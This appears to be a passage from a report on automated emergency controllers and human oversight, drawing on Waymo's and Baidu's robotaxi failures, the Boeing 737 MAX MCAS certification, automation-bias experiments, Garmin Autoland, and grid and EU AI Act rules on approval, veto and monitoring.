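Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

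KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, they can answer 70 requests a minute, which is enough for 3,000 cars that each request help once an hour. If 700 cars request help in the same minute, answering them all takes ten minutes, and the cars stuck behind those still waiting may need help as well. Callers to the telephone line also had to wait, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

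If the 7,000 crossings had been independent and none had ended in a crash, the 3/n rule would put the crash rate at a dark signal below about 1 in 2,300. But the crossings amount to only one trial of how the fleet copes with a blackout, and the fleet coped badly. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

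Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also affected mobile phone networks, and raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars blocking roads after an earthquake or during a fire. A human driver who loses phone service can still pull over or drive on. People have an advantage as a group here, even if each of them is a worse driver, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same minute.

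A second fleet failed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, this time without a power cut. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026), and the police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries. Stopping is usually safe for one car but much less safe for 100 cars in moving traffic. In April, China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

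Grid controllers could fail together, as the overvoltage relays did in Spain. If utilities installed the same learned controller at 100 substations, they would need to test all 100 copies together. The tests would need to include a shared loss of communications, the same faulty update in every copy, and a limited number of operators to answer the controllers' requests. Releasing updates to a few sites at a time would limit the damage from a bad update, but not from a blackout that reaches every site at once.

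Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster. Without this information, the city can't work out how the fleet would perform in a longer blackout.

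## Who may override whom: human oversight and certification rules

Checks by Waymo's remote staff became a bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut. Many safety rules likewise rely on a person to approve, stop or correct an automatic controller. That person can do the job only if they have enough time and know enough to recognize when the controller is wrong.

### Four ways to share control

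A person can approve every action in advance, as CenterPoint's operators did after line faults in Houston. A person can instead hold a veto, so that the controller acts unless somebody stops it, as with Auto GCAS. People can also supervise afterwards, as in the highly automated railway control that Mussi and colleagues describe, where software reschedules trains by itself and supervisors review the results and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. Finally, people may only set the limits in advance, as engineers do for a reactor's automatic shutdown.

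Approval and veto give the person the same amount of time:

time to decide = time available − controller's detection and calculation time − action time

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in five minutes. The controller takes 5 seconds to find a remedy and the switching takes two minutes, which leaves the operator 2 minutes and 55 seconds to check the plan. If checking takes four minutes, approval comes too late and the line disconnects. Giving the operator a veto instead doesn't help, because the controller must start switching before the operator has finished checking. In both cases the operator has formal authority but too little time to make an informed decision.

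Approval and veto rules differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer in time. A controller that needs approval does nothing, which risks a missed activation, while one subject to a veto goes ahead even if it is mistaken. The choice between them should therefore depend on which kind of mistake would do more harm.

| Case | Time for a person to decide | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|
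| Planning the grid for the next day | Hours | Approval |
| Restoring power after a line fault | Minutes | Approval, with a small delay |
| Connecting a reactor near Granada in 2025 | At most 27 seconds | Limits set in advance |
| F-16 in the worked example of a dive | About 1 second | Veto, if the pilot is already alert |
| Dropping a reactor's control rods | Almost none | Limits set in advance |

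Supervision after the fact can't prevent the first mistake, so it is a poor safeguard against a blackout. It suits a controller that makes many small decisions, because a supervisor can correct a bad rule before it does much harm.

Even with plenty of time to decide, a person may make the outcome worse by vetoing the controller's action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller proposes a wrong action once in 1,000 times, and that the operator blocks 60% of the wrong actions but also 1% of the right ones. In 1,000 decisions, the operator will block on average about ten right actions and 0.6 wrong ones, so about 94% of the vetoes are mistakes. The veto is still worth having if a wrong action does at least 17 times as much harm as blocking a right one.

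A utility could measure these two percentages by mixing bad plans with good ones in a simulator and giving operators only the time they would really have. TenneT's trial of GridOptions did not include any bad plans.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of two angle sensors was enough to activate it, so one broken sensor could cause a false activation. In a reactor with two-out-of-four voting, a single faulty channel would not have this effect.

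Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

Three crews faced this fault. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned the motor off with the cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and the crew flew the rest of the way with the motor off.

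The next crew to fly that aircraft did not use the cutout switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor soon after the second nose-down movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' switches, which suggests that the motor was on again. Five seconds later the automatic controller, MCAS, pushed the nose down, and 157 people died in the crash.

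### How certification missed it

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA's guidance allowed these assumptions, but neither the guidance nor Boeing's listed assumptions defined "immediate" in seconds.

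Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the broken sensor that would trigger MCAS. On the real flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's baseline for human performance therefore came from an easier emergency than the one pilots would face in flight.

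Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond in time, it classified a mistaken MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The FAA therefore required only the evidence appropriate to a "major" hazard. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The first Lion Air crew showed this was possible, but even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. If 99% of crews could save the aircraft, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such emergencies would be about 1 in 3,400. The real record may be less damning if other crews handled the fault without anyone noticing, but Boeing had no record of such cases when it made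 the assumption.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash came four months later, and engineers then changed MCAS itself. Dan Elwell of the FAA said it would operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved", according to Air101 (2019). The version the FAA approved in November 2020 also compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree by too much.

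The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to all the alerts a fault could cause, on the 737 MAX and other airliners. It also wanted validated methods for such tests, and displays that show pilots which action to take first. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

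### What experiments show about monitoring

Pilots on the 737 MAX had little warning that they would need to correct a machine, but experiments show that people also struggle when monitoring the machine is explicitly their job. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task, so divided attention was a large part of the problem.

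People also tend to trust a machine over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some volunteers in a flight simulation an aid that occasionally missed events. These volunteers responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed. Volunteers who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

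Those volunteers were students, but experts show the same tendency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists were not under an emergency deadline, so time pressure alone can't explain the effect.

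The evidence on skill loss is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out the next step without automation. This is worrying for emergency control, because a person who takes over has to understand the situation before moving any switch.

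*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in medicine. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

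Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take over from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 26 drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no urgency. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins stopping by itself. An average driver would meet that deadline, but a safety case must also cover drivers who need longer.

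More automation tends to help while it works and hurt when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found this pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. The loss was greatest when the machine went from presenting information to choosing the action. A controller that submits its plan for human approval has already chosen the action, so the approval step does not avoid this risk.

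### Can practice and better displays fix this?

Practice helps. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people were better at spotting the automation's failures after ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 driving studies and found that people took over faster if they had already done so once in the experiment. Drivers also responded faster in more urgent situations, so the 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's test probably overstates the delay in a real emergency.

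A display can help if it gives people the information they need to disagree with the machine. A reliable reading of the water level around the core might have changed what the crew did at Three Mile Island. But changing a display doesn't always improve people's responses, as Pritchett and Fleming's experiment with collision advisories showed.

The reply is convincing for emergencies that designers can foresee and that leave a few minutes to respond. Operators can practise those in a simulator, including cases where the controller is wrong. Practice doesn't give them more time to respond, however, and they can't rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of. If they practise on the real system, they may also perform worse than the controller would have.

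### The first Autoland emergency

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft, choose an airport, send radio messages and land without a pilot's help. Garmin introduced it in 2019, and the FAA certified it for the first aircraft types in 2020. More than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Thin air at that height can make people confused or unconscious within minutes. The plane landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

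FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* explains that the system activated automatically and the crew decided to leave it on, so the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* is slightly misleading. Both pilots were conscious and monitored the system. They could have disengaged it, but chose not to because conditions were complex. The aircraft's operator called this a "conservative judgment".

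The pilots had a real veto because they had time to watch what the aircraft was doing and change their minds. They also used automation in a way that is easy to miss in the four arrangements. A person may keep the final say but hand over the flying to deal with something else.

The automated messages wrongly indicated that the pilots were incapacitated. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, as quoted in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025). The messages would have misled anyone listening on the ground about whether people could still intervene. No harm was reported, but such an error could matter if an air traffic controller needed to know whether the aircraft could change course.

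The landing is weak evidence that Autoland outperforms pilots, because these pilots might have landed safely themselves. Most of the public account also comes from Garmin and the operator, both of which praised the outcome, as Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual confidence level. Even with ten such emergencies a year, collecting the 300 faultless landings needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take 30 years. Certification therefore has to rely mainly on tests done before anyone needs the system.

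### Safety levels and the human discount

Safety standards usually require more evidence when a failure would do more harm. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, each level corresponds to a range of acceptable failure rates.

| Level | Acceptable failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
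| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a dangerous condition arises once a year, and the plant may have at most one accident in 5,000 years. A controller working alone may then fail only once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires level 3. If engineers assume that an operator will catch nine failures in ten, the controller may fail once in 500 emergencies and needs only level 2. But if the operator catches only three in ten, an accident will happen about every 700 years, seven times as often as planned. Boeing's classification of MCAS depended on the same kind of assumption.

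IEC 61508 also recommends design and testing methods for each level, because the rate of hardware faults does not measure programming errors. It advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), one of the newer documents listed in *Science of Safe AI*, specifically covers AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report and does not set certification requirements.

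In aviation, DO-178C sets out what developers must show about software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition that affects a decision. Level C, the usual level for a "major" hazard, doesn't require developers to show that test coverage.

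These rules fit a learned controller badly. A programmer can explain why a line of code compares a voltage with 435 kilovolts, but nobody can trace one of a network's 13,000 parameters to a particular requirement. Coverage tests are also much less informative. In ordinary software, different inputs run different branches of the code, but a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so one test can execute nearly all its code without showing how it behaves on the next input.

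The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to supply evidence through an approach called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and test how well the network handles data it has not seen. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work alongside them and leave more autonomous systems for later. An emergency controller that acts before a pilot can respond would probably count as more autonomous.

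This makes developers define where the training data stop, but it doesn't solve the problem of emergencies outside the data. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new ways to certify systems in which perception and control are closely linked, such as an autopilot that steers by camera. Testing the camera software and the autopilot separately could miss an error that matters only when the two work together.

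### Rules for the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for high-voltage grids in the United States and much of Canada. These standards require grid companies to staff key control-room positions with certified operators. They also allow automatic emergency controls, including "remedial action schemes" that disconnect generators or customers, or change the grid's connections.

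NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" conditions. That definition covers a relay set to act when two named lines fail, but not a learned controller valued mainly because it might recognise a danger nobody specified in advance. Engineers could reduce the mismatch by letting the controller choose only among a few approved actions, and only after a fixed rule has confirmed an emergency.

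Before a company puts a new or functionally modified scheme into service, it must submit the design for a review that can take four months. That delay is manageable for a relay setting that changes every few years, but it would be impractical for a controller that its owner retrains every week, unless the reviewers approve in advance a range of changes and the tests each new version must pass.

### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

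The EU's AI Act classes some AI used in electricity supply and road traffic as "high-risk" because a failure could endanger people on a large scale. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the main requirements until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

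Aviation stays mainly under its own rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account. A learned grid controller could therefore fall directly under the Act, while a learned collision avoidance system would go through aviation certification.

A grid system's high-risk status depends on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A controller that sheds load to prevent a blackout would almost certainly qualify, but advisory systems are harder to classify.

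The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on draft guidelines published in May 2026, before the amendment took effect. In these examples, AI that detects anomalies and supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown counts as high-risk, but AI that warns the control room of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads does not. The Commission reasons that the warning system doesn't act by itself and that a wrong warning wouldn't cause an outage.

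That reasoning is weak because it overlooks missed activations. Operators who rely on warnings may stop looking for trouble when they receive none. It also assumes that an operator will recognise a wrong warning, but the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study often failed to recognise wrong suggestions. If an operator switches loads because of a false warning, the AI can still cause harm even though a person did the switching. The two examples are also hard to tell apart in practice, because preventing an outage is a decision about grid stability.

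Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it "in a safe state". They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

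That wording probably allows a controller that people can't veto in time, provided they set its limits and can switch it off beforehand. A stop button would do little for load shedding during a collapse, because a grid may have no safe state to stop in. Pressing it would leave customers connected while the frequency kept falling. The owner could instead show that operators can disable the controller in normal conditions, and that ordinary relays then take over.

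Compliance is also hard to judge. A simulator trial can show whether operators press the stop button when they should, which a checklist can't do by confirming that the button and a warning about overreliance exist. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on AI suppliers, when the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause overreliance. For example, even if a supplier warns operators not to trust the software too much, only the grid company can decide how many alarms each operator handles on a night shift.

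### Incidents, updates and responsibility

Incident reports can reveal faults that tests missed, if they describe the controller's behaviour. After the first Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light. The NTSB's account of that conversation doesn't include the repeated nose-down movements, and the next flight crashed. An automatic record of every activation would not have depended on what a tired crew chose to report.

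NERC's rules for reviewing protection systems are a useful model. When a protection system operates a breaker, its owner generally has 120 days to determine whether the system operated correctly. Errors include failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping unnecessarily. A similar record for learned controllers should also include cases where a person stopped the controller from making a mistake, since those are the only direct evidence that the human veto works.

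The AI Act's reporting rule is narrower. Suppliers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if it causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption to critical infrastructure. An operator's successful override would usually not count as a serious incident. It is debatable whether a blackout that ends the same day is "irreversible", so the deadline for reporting one is unclear.

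A system in service before the Act's requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system rather than one unit, so a company that sells its first grid controller in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years. Retraining might change how the controller responds to an overvoltage without changing the structure of its neural network. It would be safer to treat this as a significant design change, because the old test results no longer describe what the controller will do.

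For systems that continue to learn, the Act allows suppliers to plan certain changes and have them assessed at the start. That could work for small adjustments with a fixed limit on the controller's actions. For anything larger, engineers would need to rerun all the emergency tests, with a new held-back set.

Under the Act, a company that changes another's system can become legally responsible for it as the provider. The original supplier must then share its documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give reasonable access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A utility that retrains a general-purpose model to operate breakers could therefore end up responsible for a model it can't fully examine.

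New EU liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its updates introduce. The rules cover injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production in a blackout.

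When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person nearest the controls, even if they had little influence over what the system did. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A power grid operator who had only two seconds to veto a controller's action would be in this position. The operator would appear in the accident report as the last person who could have stopped the controller, even if no one had shown that a trained operator could decide that fast.
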